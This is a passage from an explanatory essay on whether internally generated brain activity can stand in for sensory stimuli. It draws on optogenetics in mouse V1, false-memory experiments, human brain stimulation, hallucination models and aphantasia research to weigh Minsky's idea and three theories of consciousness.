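When the Go stripes were faint, stimulating two of these influential neurons raised performance from 58 to 83 percent. Stimulating other members of the same ensemble did not make the ensemble respond more reliably. In a separate test with clear stripes, activating 6 to 13 neurons from outside the ensemble lowered performance from 82 to 67 percent, so extra activity in V1 did not simply encourage the mice to lick.

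The researchers then showed the mice a plain gray screen and stimulated two of the influential neurons. The whole Go ensemble became active on about 5 percent of attempts. The mice performed correctly on 71 percent of these trials, compared with 18 percent when only part of the ensemble responded. They took about as long to lick as they did after seeing real stripes.

Two neurons can therefore trigger the learned response, but they usually don't. If the 18 percent figure held for all the other attempts, stimulating the two neurons would have produced a lick only about 21 percent of the time overall. The comparison between full and partial recall also has a weakness, because the researchers controlled the laser but not whether the ensemble became active. When a mouse was especially alert, it might have been more likely both to recall the ensemble and to lick. The experiments with faint stripes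 are stronger evidence of a causal effect, since there the researchers decided when to stimulate.

How the neurons were chosen may partly explain why one team needed two and the other about 20. *Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior* contrasts choosing neurons for their influence on an ensemble with choosing them for their average response. Researchers using the second method have typically stimulated 10 to 30 neurons. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues' method needs fewer neurons, but it worked on far fewer trials when there was nothing on the screen.

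Making neurons in V1 fire does not always cause pattern completion, either. Oldenburg, Handy and colleagues (2022), in *Holographic activation of neural ensembles reveals both space and feature based cortical microcircuitry*, made ensembles of ten neurons fire 100 times in total and found that most ensembles quieted the surrounding network. Ensembles whose neurons were close together and had similar preferences caused more inhibition. According to *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, the size of an activated ensemble can determine which of two opposing effects it has on neurons with particular preferences. An experimenter who stimulates the wrong neurons, or the wrong number of them, might therefore suppress the representation they wanted to complete.

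### Activity from inside V1

All the neurons stimulated in these experiments were in V1, near the bottom of the visual system. They encode the kind of detail that Minsky thought a mind could leave out. Their signals could travel to higher areas along the usual feedforward paths. The experiments therefore replaced input from the eyes and left the higher levels to work more or less as normal, which is nearly the opposite of a simulus.

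These results also weaken Minsky's argument that reproducing low-level effects would take far too much work. If connections within the visual cortex can fill in most of a pattern, a brain might reproduce some low-level activity by activating only a few neurons. But this may work only for familiar patterns. The mice had seen the same stripes repeatedly, and producing a new scene this way would probably take much more.

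However, a neuron's position doesn't fully determine what it encodes. In the *Kanizsa illusion*, three black discs with wedges cut out of them make people see a white triangle, including edges where the page is blank. These *illusory contours* depend on how the discs are arranged, so a neuron that responds to one is responding to something the brain has inferred.

In *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, Shin, Ogando and colleagues (2025) looked for such neurons in mouse V1. They made two images that contained an illusory bar and two that rearranged the same parts so that the bar disappeared. About 4 percent of neurons in an upper layer of V1 responded to one of the images with the bar and to neither of the images without it. Higher visual areas also seemed to send more input to these neurons than to neurons that responded to the separate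 parts.

The researchers then stimulated the illusory-bar neurons, an average of 18 at a time, while showing the mice no image. A program trained on responses to the four real images identified the matching illusory bar about 40 percent of the time, using only the activity of V1 neurons they had not stimulated. Chance would be 25 percent, and the program was right 48 percent of the time when the mice saw an image. Stimulating a similar number of neurons for the separate parts did not make the rest of V1 respond this way.

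So V1 can complete a pattern that represents an inferred object even when the eyes provide no image. Shin and colleagues propose that higher areas first infer the contour and send it down to V1, where these neurons spread the inference. If this is right, imagining an object could also start in higher areas and recruit local circuits to fill in some detail.

The effect on higher areas is less certain. Shin and colleagues report that stimulating neurons for the parts recreated the illusory bar in those areas, while stimulating the illusory-bar neurons did not. But the program's median accuracy was 27.8 percent for the first kind of stimulation and 27.5 percent for the second, and only the first was significantly above chance. The first also included twice as many ensembles, and all the data came from two mice. The study didn't test behavior, so it doesn't show whether the mice would have responded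 as if a bar were there.

### Fear of a harmless box

Memory experiments come closer to Minsky's proposal. The hippocampus, which is important for memory, receives information that sensory areas have already processed heavily, and many of its neurons are active only when the animal is in certain places. In 2012, Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues at MIT used mice whose recently active neurons produced a light-sensitive protein, unless the mice's food contained the drug doxycycline. The researchers withdrew the drug before a mouse entered a box and restored it afterwards, so that they could label the neurons that had been active there.

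Researchers gave mice electric shocks in one box and labeled neurons that were active there, then moved the mice to another box where nothing bad had happened. When light reactivated the labeled neurons, the mice froze, a typical sign of fear. Other mice had also received shocks, but their labeled neurons had been active in a harmless box. Light did not make these mice freeze, so the response depended on which memory the researchers activated.

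In 2013, the same laboratory used this method to create a false memory. It took three steps:

1. A mouse explored box A, which was harmless, and the researchers labeled the neurons in its *dentate gyrus* (a part of the hippocampus) that became active.
2. They put the mouse in box B and gave it shocks while using light to reactivate the neurons from box A.
3. They returned the mouse to box A without any light, and it froze more than control mice did.

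The mice had never received a shock in box A. Their representation of that box had stood in for the box itself while they learned to fear it. The fear was specific, since the mice did not show it in a third box. Recalling the false memory also activated downstream regions similar to those activated by recalling a real one.

This is probably the closest anyone has come to building one of Minsky's K-lines. A drug controlled which neurons it attached to, and a laser reactivated them. The mice learned to fear box A even though the researchers did not recreate its light, smell or texture through the senses.

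Low-level representations may still have contributed, because the hippocampus sends signals back to the cortex. Reactivating hippocampal neurons could therefore also have reactivated the cortex's representations of some of the box's sights and smells. To show that the high-level state was enough, researchers would have to block this feedback and test whether the mice still learned. The method also failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, where the groups of neurons active in different boxes overlap much more. Reactivating a set of neurons works best when the set belongs to one memory and the timing of the neurons' activity doesn't matter much.

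The false-memory experiment shows that reactivating the labeled neurons matches the real stimulus in one important way, because the researchers tested the mice in the real box A. But freezing is only one response. A mouse in box A could also find its way around, and the experiment did not show that reactivating the neurons would let it do that.

### Tipping a monkey's judgment

Experiments on monkeys provide evidence from higher visual areas. In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome trained monkeys to watch moving dots on a screen and report their direction. Some of the dots moved together and the rest moved at random, which made the task difficult. The researchers electrically stimulated small clusters of neurons in the motion area MT. If the neurons preferred upward motion, the monkeys became more likely to report that the dots were moving up.

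Arash Afraz, Roozbeh Kiani and Hossein Esteky found a similar effect for faces in 2006. Their monkeys judged whether very noisy pictures showed a face or something else. Stimulating face-selective sites in the inferior temporal cortex made the monkeys choose "face" more often, but stimulating other sites in that area did not. The effect was larger where the neurons were more selective for faces. It also depended on exactly when the researchers delivered the current, as would be expected if the stimulation has to arrive while the brain is processing the picture.

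These studies show that activity at a fairly high level can influence a decision about what is present. They don't show that it can do so alone, because the monkeys always had something to look at. When a picture is ambiguous, changing a monkey's choice between "face" and "not a face" takes only a little stimulation, much less than it would take to replace a clear picture of a face. Similarly, in the two-route rabbit, raising *o* would make flight more likely even when *o* could not reproduce the full effect of a fox.

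### What people see during stimulation

Surgeons sometimes stimulate the brains of patients with epilepsy before an operation, and the patients can describe what they experience. Marshel and colleagues note that patients have reported spots of light, patterns, shapes, colors and motion when surgeons stimulated V1. These sensations are simple, but they don't require a matching object in view.

Stimulating higher visual areas seldom produces complete faces or objects. In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues described a patient who was looking at his doctor when they stimulated face-selective parts of his fusiform gyrus. "You just turned into somebody else," he said. The doctor's features seemed to sag and shift, while other objects changed much less. In 2017, Gerwin Schalk and colleagues described a patient who saw parts of faces appear on objects such as a box and a ball. Stimulating nearby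 color-selective sites made him see rainbow colors. Only the first patient needed to be looking at a face, but in both cases the stimulation changed or added to something already in view.

Fuller scenes do occur. In 1963, the neurosurgeons Wilder Penfield and Phanor Perot reported that stimulating the temporal lobe had made some patients hear music or voices, or see familiar people and places. This happened to 40 of the 520 patients in whom they had stimulated that region. All of them had epilepsy, so in some cases the current may have set off activity that already tended to occur in their seizures. (Stimulation in yet another region can make a person feel that someone is standing nearby.)

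Reza Azadi, Arash Afraz and colleagues studied the role of the visible image more systematically in 2023. They trained macaques to keep their eyes on a picture and report when light had activated neurons in their inferior temporal cortex. How well the monkeys detected the stimulation depended heavily on which picture they were looking at. The monkeys had the most difficulty detecting it when the screen was blank.

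This counts somewhat against the strongest version of Minsky's claim, that a high-level state is enough to stand in for an object. If that were true, we might expect the effect of stimulation to be most noticeable when there was nothing else to see. Instead, stimulating a high-level area seems mostly to distort what the eyes already provide. This would fit with the evidence that feedback often adjusts how neurons respond to other inputs, since feedback has less to adjust when the screen is blank.

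However, the stimulation was crude. A real face causes a particular pattern of activity across many patches of cortex, with some neurons firing more and others less. An electrode or a light source activates a clump of neighboring neurons together, which may create a pattern that no face would cause. If this stimulation fails to produce a complete face, high-level activity may not be enough, or the researchers may not have reproduced it well enough. To tell which, researchers would need to control neurons in high-level areas as precisely as Marshel and colleagues did in V1.

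### Did the mice see stripes or learn a signal?

Deisseroth told Goldman that his team could "make an animal perceive something specific that in fact is not really there". But perhaps the laser caused an unfamiliar sensation, and the mice learned that one version of it meant water. If so, they could have responded without perceiving the absent stimulus.

This matters for Minsky's claim even if we ignore what the mice experienced, because the response has to come from the representation that the stimulus would have activated. If the mice had learned to treat the laser as a new signal, it would just have been another stimulus, even though it entered through the skull.

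Several results make this explanation plausible. Six of the seven mice needed sessions that paired stimulation with faint stripes before they responded correctly to stimulation alone. The researchers gave water and air puffs on the stimulation trials, so the mice had a reason to learn whatever signal they could detect. Three of the seven mice eventually learned to tell apart ensembles of randomly chosen neurons, which had no natural connection to stripes.

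Other results are harder to explain as a learned signal. Marshel and colleagues tested four mice that had never been trained on the task. Stimulating neurons that preferred vertical or horizontal stripes still made the surrounding network respond much as it did to real stripes. Stimulating equally large random groups did not, although the laser activated both kinds of group about equally well in these mice. So the resemblance did not require training, though training made it stronger. But these mice had no task, so the experiment can't show whether they would have acted on the resemblance.

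In their best behavioral control, the researchers switched to new ensembles of neurons with the same preferences at a slightly different depth, which the laser had never targeted. Three mice could immediately tell the new vertical and horizontal ensembles apart. A fourth mouse also succeeded, even though the researchers had never paired its new ensembles with visible stripes. By contrast, mice could not transfer what they had learned about one set of random neurons to a new set. If the mice had only memorized how it felt when particular neurons fired, they should have failed with both kinds of new ensemble.

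The comparison with random neurons is not perfectly fair. In the trained mice, the laser activated a smaller proportion of neurons in the random ensembles, which could have made them harder to detect. Also, after the researchers paired the random ensembles with stripes during training, stimulating them began to recruit neurons that preferred the same stripes. This makes it harder to distinguish the two explanations, because an arbitrary signal can become connected to a representation and then activate it. The artificial ensembles that Carrillo-Reid and colleagues created in 2016 also suggest this.

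The trained mice were probably responding through much the same representation that real stripes activate, because the transfer to new neurons is difficult to explain otherwise. But their licking doesn't show whether they saw stripes. A mouse could lick in the same way if it saw clear stripes, a vague flicker with a vertical tilt, or nothing at all.

Carrillo-Reid and colleagues suggest that ensembles in V1 are "perceptual states" rather than mere sensory responses. They point out that the Go ensemble also became active when mice mistakenly licked for the wrong stripes, and that the mice licked in front of a gray screen even without a reward. Both findings suggest that the ensemble influences the decision to lick, but a system could have such an ensemble and act on it without anything looking like stripes to it.

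Salzman and colleagues rewarded their monkeys for reporting the real direction of the dots, so a monkey that learned to treat the current as a signal and follow it would have lost rewards whenever the dots moved the other way. Azadi and colleagues instead trained their monkeys to report the stimulation itself, so the monkeys' ability to detect it can't show what it looked like to them.

Elia Shahbazi, Arash Afraz and colleagues investigated this in 2024. They again trained macaques to report stimulation of the inferior temporal cortex, then used machine learning to alter the picture on the screen, searching for changes that the monkeys would mistake for stimulation. Some altered pictures fooled the monkeys often, which would be surprising if stimulation had felt like a tap on the head or some other nonvisual signal. Which pictures fooled them also depended on what they had been looking at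 and on which part of the cortex the researchers stimulated. Stimulation therefore probably made the monkeys see the picture on the screen change when it hadn't.

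## When does activation from within become an experience?

The macaques that mistook altered pictures for brain stimulation had probably seen something change. When Minsky imagined Professor Challenger, he got angry, but he does not report seeing anyone. Activity inside the brain had an effect in both cases, but it seems to have caused a visual experience only in the monkeys.

Hallucination and aphantasia make this difference easier to study. In a hallucination, a person experiences something absent as if they were perceiving it. People with aphantasia report that they can't form visual images at will, although researchers can sometimes tell what they are trying to imagine from activity in their visual cortex. People with aphantasia can also think about absent things. So neither a thought about an object nor a trace of it in the visual cortex seems to guarantee an experience of it.

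### Hearing a tone that nobody played

If a sound and a picture keep occurring together, people may start to hear the sound when only the picture appears. D. G. Ellson reported such hallucinations in 1941. Powers, Mathys and Corlett used a similar method to find out why some people hallucinate more easily than others (*Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, 2017).

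Researchers asked 59 people to listen for a faint tone in white noise while a checkerboard was on a screen. At first the tone was usually present and just loud enough to detect. Over 360 trials, the researchers made it quieter or left it out more and more often. They counted each report of a tone on a trial without one as a conditioned hallucination.

About half of the participants heard voices every day. Some of them had a psychotic illness, while others had no diagnosis and explained their voices in metaphysical terms. The participants who didn't hear voices also included people with and without a psychotic illness. Every group sometimes reported hearing tones that weren't played, but voice-hearers did so more often and with more confidence, whether or not they were ill.

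Powers and colleagues explain this by the weight that people give to their expectations. A simplified version of their model is

belief = (ν × expectation + evidence) / (ν + 1)

where ν is the weight of the expectation relative to the evidence. Suppose that the checkerboard leads someone to expect a tone with a probability of 0.8, and that their ears provide no evidence of one, which counts as 0. If ν is 1, their belief that there was a tone comes to 0.4. If ν is 3, it comes to 0.6, and they will probably report hearing it. When the researchers fitted their full model to people's answers, ν was higher in voice-hearers. Psychotic illness had a different effect. People who had one were slower to adjust when the checkerboard stopped being a reliable sign of the tone.

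An unsure participant might have pressed the button only because a tone seemed likely. Powers and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Areas of the auditory cortex that respond to real tones were more active when people reported an absent tone than when they correctly said there was none. In the model, the groups also differed in how they formed the belief that there was a tone, but not in how they turned this belief into an answer. Neither reason is decisive. White noise sometimes contains a little extra sound near the pitch of the tone, which could both activate these areas and make people answer yes. The model can separate perception from decision only by making assumptions about how each works.

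The link with proneness to hallucination is also less consistent than this experiment suggests. In *Investigating the lateralisation of experimentally induced auditory verbal hallucinations*, people more prone to hallucinations reported hearing fewer words that weren't there after conditioning, although the statistical evidence was weak.

Even if the participants really heard the tone, their experience wasn't a case of high-level representations alone standing in for a stimulus. A pure tone is little more than a pitch, so a representation without its sensory detail would contain almost nothing. A learned association between two stimuli seems to have started the process, which then involved auditory areas that represent the tone itself.

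Conditioning can make an absent stimulus affect behavior, but that doesn't show that anyone experienced the stimulus. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* describes an experiment by the psychologist Peter Holland, in which rats learned that a tone came before sugar. He then played the tone without giving them sugar, and made them ill. Afterwards the rats avoided sugar, though they had never been ill after eating it. The representation evoked by the tone had stood in for the sugar while they learned to dislike it. This is a clear as-if response, but a rat can't report whether it tasted anything.

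### Pictures after sight loss

In 1760, the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet described the hallucinations of his grandfather, Charles Lullin. According to *Beyond Hyperexcitability*, a review of the condition now named after Bonnet, Lullin was 89 and had begun to see men, women, birds and buildings after cataract surgery. He knew that none of them were real. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have lost some or all of their sight but have no mental illness that would explain their hallucinations. About half of people with impaired vision see simple hallucinations, such as flashes and dots, and about 15 percent see complex ones, such as faces and animals.

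These last figures come from *Charles Bonnet Syndrome* (Reichert, Seriès and Storkey, 2013), which used an artificial network to investigate why a loss of input would produce pictures. The network had an input layer, which held the image, and three layers above it, with signals running both up and down. The researchers trained one version on handwritten digits and another on squares and triangles, so that each learned to generate images like those in its training set.

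The explanation depends on *homeostasis*, the tendency of neurons to keep their average activity near a set level. In the model, each unit switches on with probability s(input + b), where s is the logistic function from the rabbit example and *b* measures how excitable the unit is. The network adjusts *b* slowly:

change in b = η × (target activity − recent activity)

where η sets the speed. Suppose that a unit has a *b* of −3 and normally receives an input of 3 from other units. It's then on half the time. If the input disappears, it is on only about 5 percent of the time, and *b* starts to rise. Once *b* reaches zero, the unit is on half the time again, with no input at all.

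A single unit like this would only flicker at random, but in a trained network, units that represent parts of the same digit excite each other, so the recovered activity forms digits. When Reichert and colleagues blanked the image, the network stayed quiet for a while, then abruptly began to represent digits or shapes. Patients who suddenly lose their sight often begin to hallucinate after a similar delay of hours or days. When the researchers blanked only the top half of the image, hallucinated shapes appeared in that half and were mostly small enough to fit inside it. The network had therefore generated a position and a size as well as a type of shape.

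Reichert and colleagues also tested what each layer contributed. Without the top layer, the network couldn't learn to generate whole objects, so it couldn't hallucinate them either. When the researchers permanently silenced the first layer above the image, the higher layers adapted and produced hallucinations without it. But when they silenced that layer in a network that was already hallucinating, the hallucinations stopped.

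This could explain an odd clinical result. One patient had complex hallucinations after damage to early visual areas, and magnetic pulses meant to suppress those areas further stopped the hallucinations for a time. High-level activity can apparently come to depend on low-level activity, even if it could have occurred without it.

The low layers did fill in. Even though the input image stayed blank, they held activity specific to the hallucinated object, which they couldn't have produced without feedback. But the published pictures are weaker evidence of this than they look. To find out what a layer represented, the researchers copied its state into a second network, which worked down from that layer to an image. The top layer's state would therefore yield a detailed picture even if nothing below it in the first network had changed.

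### One active category, one whole picture

*Modelling phenomenological differences in aetiologically distinct visual hallucinations using deep neural networks* (Suzuki, Seth and Schwartzman, 2024) describes three ways in which hallucinations vary with their cause: how complex they are, how realistic they look, and whether they appear spontaneously or develop from something in view. People with Parkinson's disease or Lewy body dementia typically see lifelike people or animals that appear spontaneously. Psychedelic drugs more often distort what a person is already looking at, and these hallucinations tend to be less realistic.

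To imitate these differences, the researchers used a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. They chose a unit and changed an image in up to a thousand steps, each calculated to make that unit more active. Choosing a unit in the top layer, such as the one for volcanoes, produced recognizable objects, while choosing a lower layer produced simple repeating patterns. Adding a second network, which had learned what natural images look like, made the results more realistic. Patients and people who had taken psychedelics judged that the images meant for their own kind of hallucination were representative of what they had seen.

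The active unit for "volcano" encodes almost nothing about how a particular volcano looks, so the method has to work out a picture that would activate it. Minsky thought a mind could skip this calculation. The images show what a high-level state might look like if a brain filled in the details, but not whether a brain does this or has to do it before the person experiences anything. Suzuki and colleagues don't claim that their method copies what goes wrong in patients' brains.

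### Half awake and half dreaming

*Modeling the hallucinatory effects of classical psychedelics* proposes that drugs such as LSD and psilocybin push the waking brain part of the way into a dream. The model uses a training method called the *wake-sleep algorithm*. In its wake phase, images drive the network from the bottom up, and the connections that run downwards learn to reproduce the resulting activity. In its sleep phase, the network generates activity from the top down, and the upward connections learn from that. In the simplest version, the activity of a layer between the top and the image is roughly

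activity = (1 − α) × signal from below + α × signal from above

with α at 0 in the wake phase and 1 in the sleep phase. To imitate a drug, the researchers raised α while the network was processing an image.

At low values of α, a handwritten digit gained extra strokes. At the highest values, the image was unrelated to the original digit but still had a digit's smooth strokes and rough form. Digit-like patterns also appeared when the input was completely black, much as people on psychedelics see things with their eyes closed. A network trained on photographs produced only ripples, because it was not powerful enough to generate realistic scenes. Adding random noise to a trained network instead of raising α produced something like television static.

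In this model, the change affects every layer at once, but the hallucination's structure comes from the higher layers, and the lowest layer fills in completely. Other researchers have proposed nearly the opposite, that psychedelics weaken high-level expectations and so give signals from below more influence. A 2024 brain-imaging study found stronger signals from frontal areas to visual areas during psychedelic hallucinations, which fits the waking-dream idea better. The study doesn't show that the dream-like process causes the hallucinations, and the editors and reviewers at the journal *eLife* doubted that the model applies to these drugs in particular. Raising α might equally describe some other kind of hallucination.

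All these models were built to generate pictures, or at least patterns that researchers can turn into pictures, so they provide little evidence about whether someone could experience an object or a person with hardly any sensory detail.

### Someone behind her

Some people feel strongly that another person is nearby without seeing, hearing or touching anyone. This *felt presence* is the closest experience to Minsky's description of someone who senses that a thing is there but recalls almost no details of it. Arzy, Seeck and colleagues (2006), in *Induction of an illusory shadow person*, produced it repeatedly in a 22-year-old woman while preparing her for epilepsy surgery. They passed a current through her left temporoparietal junction, an area that combines information about the body from several senses.

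When she was lying down, she felt that a young person of uncertain sex was behind her. "He is behind me, almost at my body, but I do not feel it," she said. When she sat up and put her arms around her knees, the man seemed to be sitting too, with his arms around her, which she found unpleasant. When she held a card for a language test, he seemed to want to take it from her and stop her from reading.

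This looks a lot like a stimulus. She had no face or voice to respond to, yet she reacted to a person with a position and even an intention, as Minsky reacted to a scheming rival. But Arzy and colleagues noticed that the man kept copying her posture. They concluded that she was perceiving her own body and mistaking it for someone else's, because the current had disturbed how her brain combined touch, movement and the position of her limbs.

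If they are right, the experience had sensory input. Signals from her own joints and skin would have supplied the man's position and posture, and her brain would have wrongly assigned those signals to someone else. The current started the process in a high-level area, but that area would have been processing real low-level information. Her case therefore shows that a person can experience someone's presence without any visual detail, but it doesn't show that high-level activity alone can produce this experience.

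Olaf Blanke, one of the researchers, and his colleagues later used a robot to induce a similar feeling. National Geographic reports the same interpretation of that work, that people feel themselves a short distance from where they are. It also reports that three of the team's patients had felt a family member behind them, which is harder to explain this way. Signals from a patient's own body could explain where the visitor was sitting, but not why it was a relative. The relative's identity probably did come from a high-level representation of a particular person, though nobody has tested whether that representation would have been enough without the bodily signals.

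### Imagined pain and hypnotic pain

Studies of pain allow a more direct comparison, since researchers can ask people to imagine pain or lead them to experience it without changing the stimulus. In 2004, Stuart Derbyshire and colleagues scanned people's brains while causing them real pain, using hypnosis to suggest pain, and asking them to imagine it.

Hypnosis produced an experience of pain with no painful stimulus. According to Hypnosis and Suggestion's *Hypnosis and pain research (hypnotic analgesia research)*, real and hypnotic pain both activated the thalamus, the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the prefrontal cortex, while imagined pain activated these areas only slightly. Hypnotic pain also activated the primary somatosensory cortex, the first area of the cortex to process touch. This area was not active during real or imagined pain, according to The Scientist's *Approaching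 Pain's Layers through Hypnosis*.

In both cases the idea of pain came from inside, but only the hypnotic pain hurt. The early somatosensory area was active during hypnotic pain and not during imagined pain, which is compatible with the view that low levels have to fill in before people feel anything. Yet the same area was also inactive during real pain, so either it isn't necessary for pain or the scans missed some of its activity. The insula and anterior cingulate also respond to many events that attract attention, painful or not. A person who suddenly believes that something is hurting them will pay attention to it, and this could account for part of the difference.

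The comparison doesn't show why hypnosis worked when imagination failed. People under hypnosis may have produced the same representation more strongly, or may not have noticed that they were producing it themselves. In a second study, summarized by the patients' organization Conquer Chiari, 14 people rated laser pain and hypnotic pain as about equally intense and unpleasant, but rated the laser pain as more real. This suggests that the strength of pain and its apparent reality can vary separately. The strength of activity in the pain network was related to how real the laser pain seemed, but not to how real the hypnotic pain seemed.

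These findings depend on people's reports of pain. Brain scans make it unlikely that the hypnotized participants reported pain only to be polite, but no pattern of brain activity can replace their reports as evidence that they felt pain.

### Content without a picture

About 4 percent of people have aphantasia. *A neural model of conscious mental imagery and aphantasia* (Liu, 2026) describes a test that asks people to imagine a beaver and a fox and say which is longer. People with aphantasia were as accurate as everyone else, but slower. They had the information and must have found some way to use it, although they reported that no picture came to mind.

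People with aphantasia may form images without being aware of them. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, found that V1 became active when people with aphantasia tried to imagine something, and that its activity carried information about what they were trying to imagine. UNSW's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025) describes this as an image that remains unconscious. *Aphantasia* reports a much smaller experiment, which included only three people with aphantasia, in which researchers could also tell from early visual cortex which of two striped patterns a person was holding in memory.

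Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery in aphantasia*, reject the idea of an unconscious image. They argue that a mental image should resemble the activity that seeing the object would cause, and that the activity in these studies did not. Liu found a similar mismatch in a higher visual area, part of the left fusiform gyrus. Seeing and imagining produced shared patterns there in people with typical imagery but not in people with aphantasia, although the region was about equally active in both groups during imagery.

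A program can decode letters from neural activity that encodes nothing about their shapes, as long as the letter A always makes one group of neurons fire and the letter B always makes another group fire. Chang and colleagues' result shows that V1 carried information about what people were trying to imagine, but it doesn't show whether this information was in a form that could have given them a picture.

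This also makes aphantasia a less conclusive test of whether early visual activity is enough for experience. The pattern in V1 was abnormal, and that might be why the person saw nothing. If V1 had contained the normal pattern for an image and the person had still seen nothing, we could conclude that early visual activity is not enough.

### What flicker makes people see

People with aphantasia can still have visual experiences from within. In *Ganzflicker*, a screen alternates rapidly between red and black, and more than 80 percent of people see things that aren't on the screen. People with aphantasia often do too. This suggests that they have trouble starting an image deliberately, but that their visual system can still produce one when flicker drives it from the bottom up.

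*Beyond vividness* (Chkhaidze, Reeder and colleagues, 2025) analyzed descriptions that more than 4,000 people wrote after about ten minutes of Ganzflicker. People with strong imagery tended to describe complex and natural things, while those with weak imagery mostly described geometric patterns. The researchers propose that early visual areas can generate lines and grids in almost anyone, but that seeing a face or landscape requires higher areas to combine simple features into something meaningful. People with weak imagery may have less coordination between these levels.

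If this is correct, internal activity can become an experience without a high-level representation of an object. A person who sees a grid has something like low-level content with no high-level interpretation, which is the reverse of a simulus. But flicker is a strong visual stimulus, and the evidence for what people saw is their own descriptions. Many participants had found the study through popular articles about it. Those who call their imagery vivid may also write more vividly, so the study can't fully separate richer hallucinations from richer descriptions of them.

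### Frightening stories without pictures

Reports of aphantasia would be easier to trust if the condition also affected something people can't easily control. Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson had found that people with aphantasia show little or no bias in binocular rivalry after trying to imagine one of the patterns. In 2021, Marcus Wicken, Keogh and Pearson looked for an emotional difference.

Researchers had people sit in a dark room and read stories that started calmly and became frightening, such as a swim in the sea that turned dangerous. They measured each person's skin conductance, which rises when fear or excitement makes people sweat slightly. It rose as the stories went on in people with typical imagery, but hardly changed in people with aphantasia. Both groups reacted about equally to frightening photographs, so the people with aphantasia did not have weak bodily reactions in general.

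This is some of the best evidence against the idea that a summary is enough to arouse emotion. The readers with aphantasia presumably understood that a swimmer was in danger, but this had little effect on their skin response. Something that imagery normally adds seems to matter for arousing emotion.

It isn't clear that the missing part was sensory detail. The high-level state itself may have been weaker, as with the difference between imagining a running dog and reading about one. Researchers would have to measure that state before they could count the weak skin response as evidence against Minsky. Skin conductance is also only one part of fear, so a reader with aphantasia could have been worried about the swimmer without sweating.

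The experiment also can't show whether the *experience* of an image causes the fear. A strong visual representation might cause the experience and the sweating separately. If so, an equally strong but unconscious representation would cause the same sweating.

### Generation, integration and amplification

Liu proposes a model of what has to happen after the visual cortex becomes active. In the first stage, *generation*, the brain retrieves what it knows about an object, such as an apple, and reactivates sensory areas. *Integration* then binds features such as shape and color into a coherent object that resembles something seen. In *amplification*, attention and a network of frontal and parietal areas strengthen this representation until it crosses a threshold and becomes conscious.

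In the model, vividness varies by degree. Someone with poor integration may have a faint or fragmented image, but someone whose representations never cross the threshold has none. Liu concludes that people with aphantasia can generate content but have trouble integrating and amplifying it. His scans showed weaker connections between their left fusiform region and prefrontal cortex. While they tried to imagine, a network that normally redirects attention to unexpected events was also unusually active. He suggests that this network may interfere with imagery.

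In *Aphantasia and the Mechanisms of Visual Mental Imagery*, Bartolomeo (2026) reaches the similar view that people with lifelong aphantasia have visual representations but impaired access to them. But "access" may cover two problems. The representation could be complete but fail to reach the frontal areas because it isn't amplified, or it could never have taken the form of an image, which would leave the frontal areas nothing to receive. The missing overlap between seeing and imagining suggests the second problem, and the weak connections could cause either.

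A single explanation may not fit everyone with aphantasia. Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, proposes treating the term as a general label for a range of imagery deficits, like agnosia, which covers several different problems with recognizing things. Imagery might then fail at different stages in two people who both say they see nothing, and averaging their brain scans could produce a pattern that matches neither person's.

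### What three theories would expect

A theory of consciousness should predict whether someone would experience a stimulus. Suppose that a person's high-level visual areas enter the state that Challenger's face would cause, while lower visual areas stay inactive. Three well-known theories make different predictions about whether the person would experience seeing the face.

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's *recurrent processing theory* holds that visual experience arises when higher and lower visual areas exchange signals in a loop. On this theory, the first wave of activity from the eyes is not conscious, however high it reaches. The person would have no visual experience of Challenger, because the lower areas aren't taking part, though the stimulus might still make them angry.

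Bernard Baars proposed *global workspace theory*, and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed it into a theory of the brain. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once, such as memory, speech and planning. This doesn't require the early visual areas. If the brain broadcasts the representation of Challenger, the person will be conscious of him, perhaps as a rival without a clear face. If it broadcasts only Anger, they will be angry without knowing why. Liu's amplification stage comes from this theory.

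*Higher-order theories*, such as the philosopher David Rosenthal's, hold that a mental state is conscious only if the person also represents themselves as being in that state. This higher-order representation is about the person's own seeing or thinking, whereas a high-level representation of Challenger is about Challenger. The simulus alone would therefore not be conscious, but it would be if the person also had the right higher-order representation. In some versions of the theory, that representation could produce an experience of seeing Challenger even if the visual areas were inactive.

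### Where the evidence can decide

Complex hallucinations after damage to early visual areas, and reports of imagery after almost complete damage to V1, count against any version of recurrent processing theory that requires V1. They don't rule out a version in which the recurrent loop runs between higher areas. One patient's hallucinations stopped when magnetic pulses suppressed early visual areas, which seems to support the theory. But in Reichert and colleagues' network, silencing a low layer also stopped the higher layers from representing objects. The pulses might have removed the content of the hallucination altogether, in which case their effect wouldn't be evidence about what makes content conscious.

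Chang and colleagues' finding shows that information about an object can be present in V1 without producing an experience of it. This doesn't directly contradict any of the three theories, but it is hardest to explain under recurrent processing theory, because the information presumably reached V1 through feedback. Defenders of that theory could reply that the abnormal pattern shows the normal loop never formed.

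Global workspace theory would predict the weak connections between the fusiform region and the prefrontal cortex. Higher-order theories could accommodate them too, since many of their supporters also place the crucial representation in the prefrontal cortex. But neither theory can easily explain the beaver and the fox without an added claim about format. People with aphantasia can compare the animals, talk about them and remember the answer, so information about the animals' sizes must be widely available in the brain. To explain why these people see no beaver, a supporter of global workspace theory has to say that their brains broadcast facts about its size but no visual representation of it. That's plausible, but it means that broadcasting a high-level summary would make a person conscious of a fact without necessarily giving them anything like perception.

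Behavioral tests can show that a visual representation is weak or missing, but not whether a person experiences one that is present, because an unconscious image might also affect binocular rivalry, pupil size and skin conductance. Researchers therefore depend on reports, which favor some theories from the start. A person can describe an image only if the information reaches memory and speech, so every reported image has already met something close to global workspace theory's condition for consciousness. If recurrent activity in the visual cortex sometimes produced an experience that didn't reach memory and speech, the person would say they had seen nothing.

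## Can artificial agents learn from imagined inputs that lack sensory detail?

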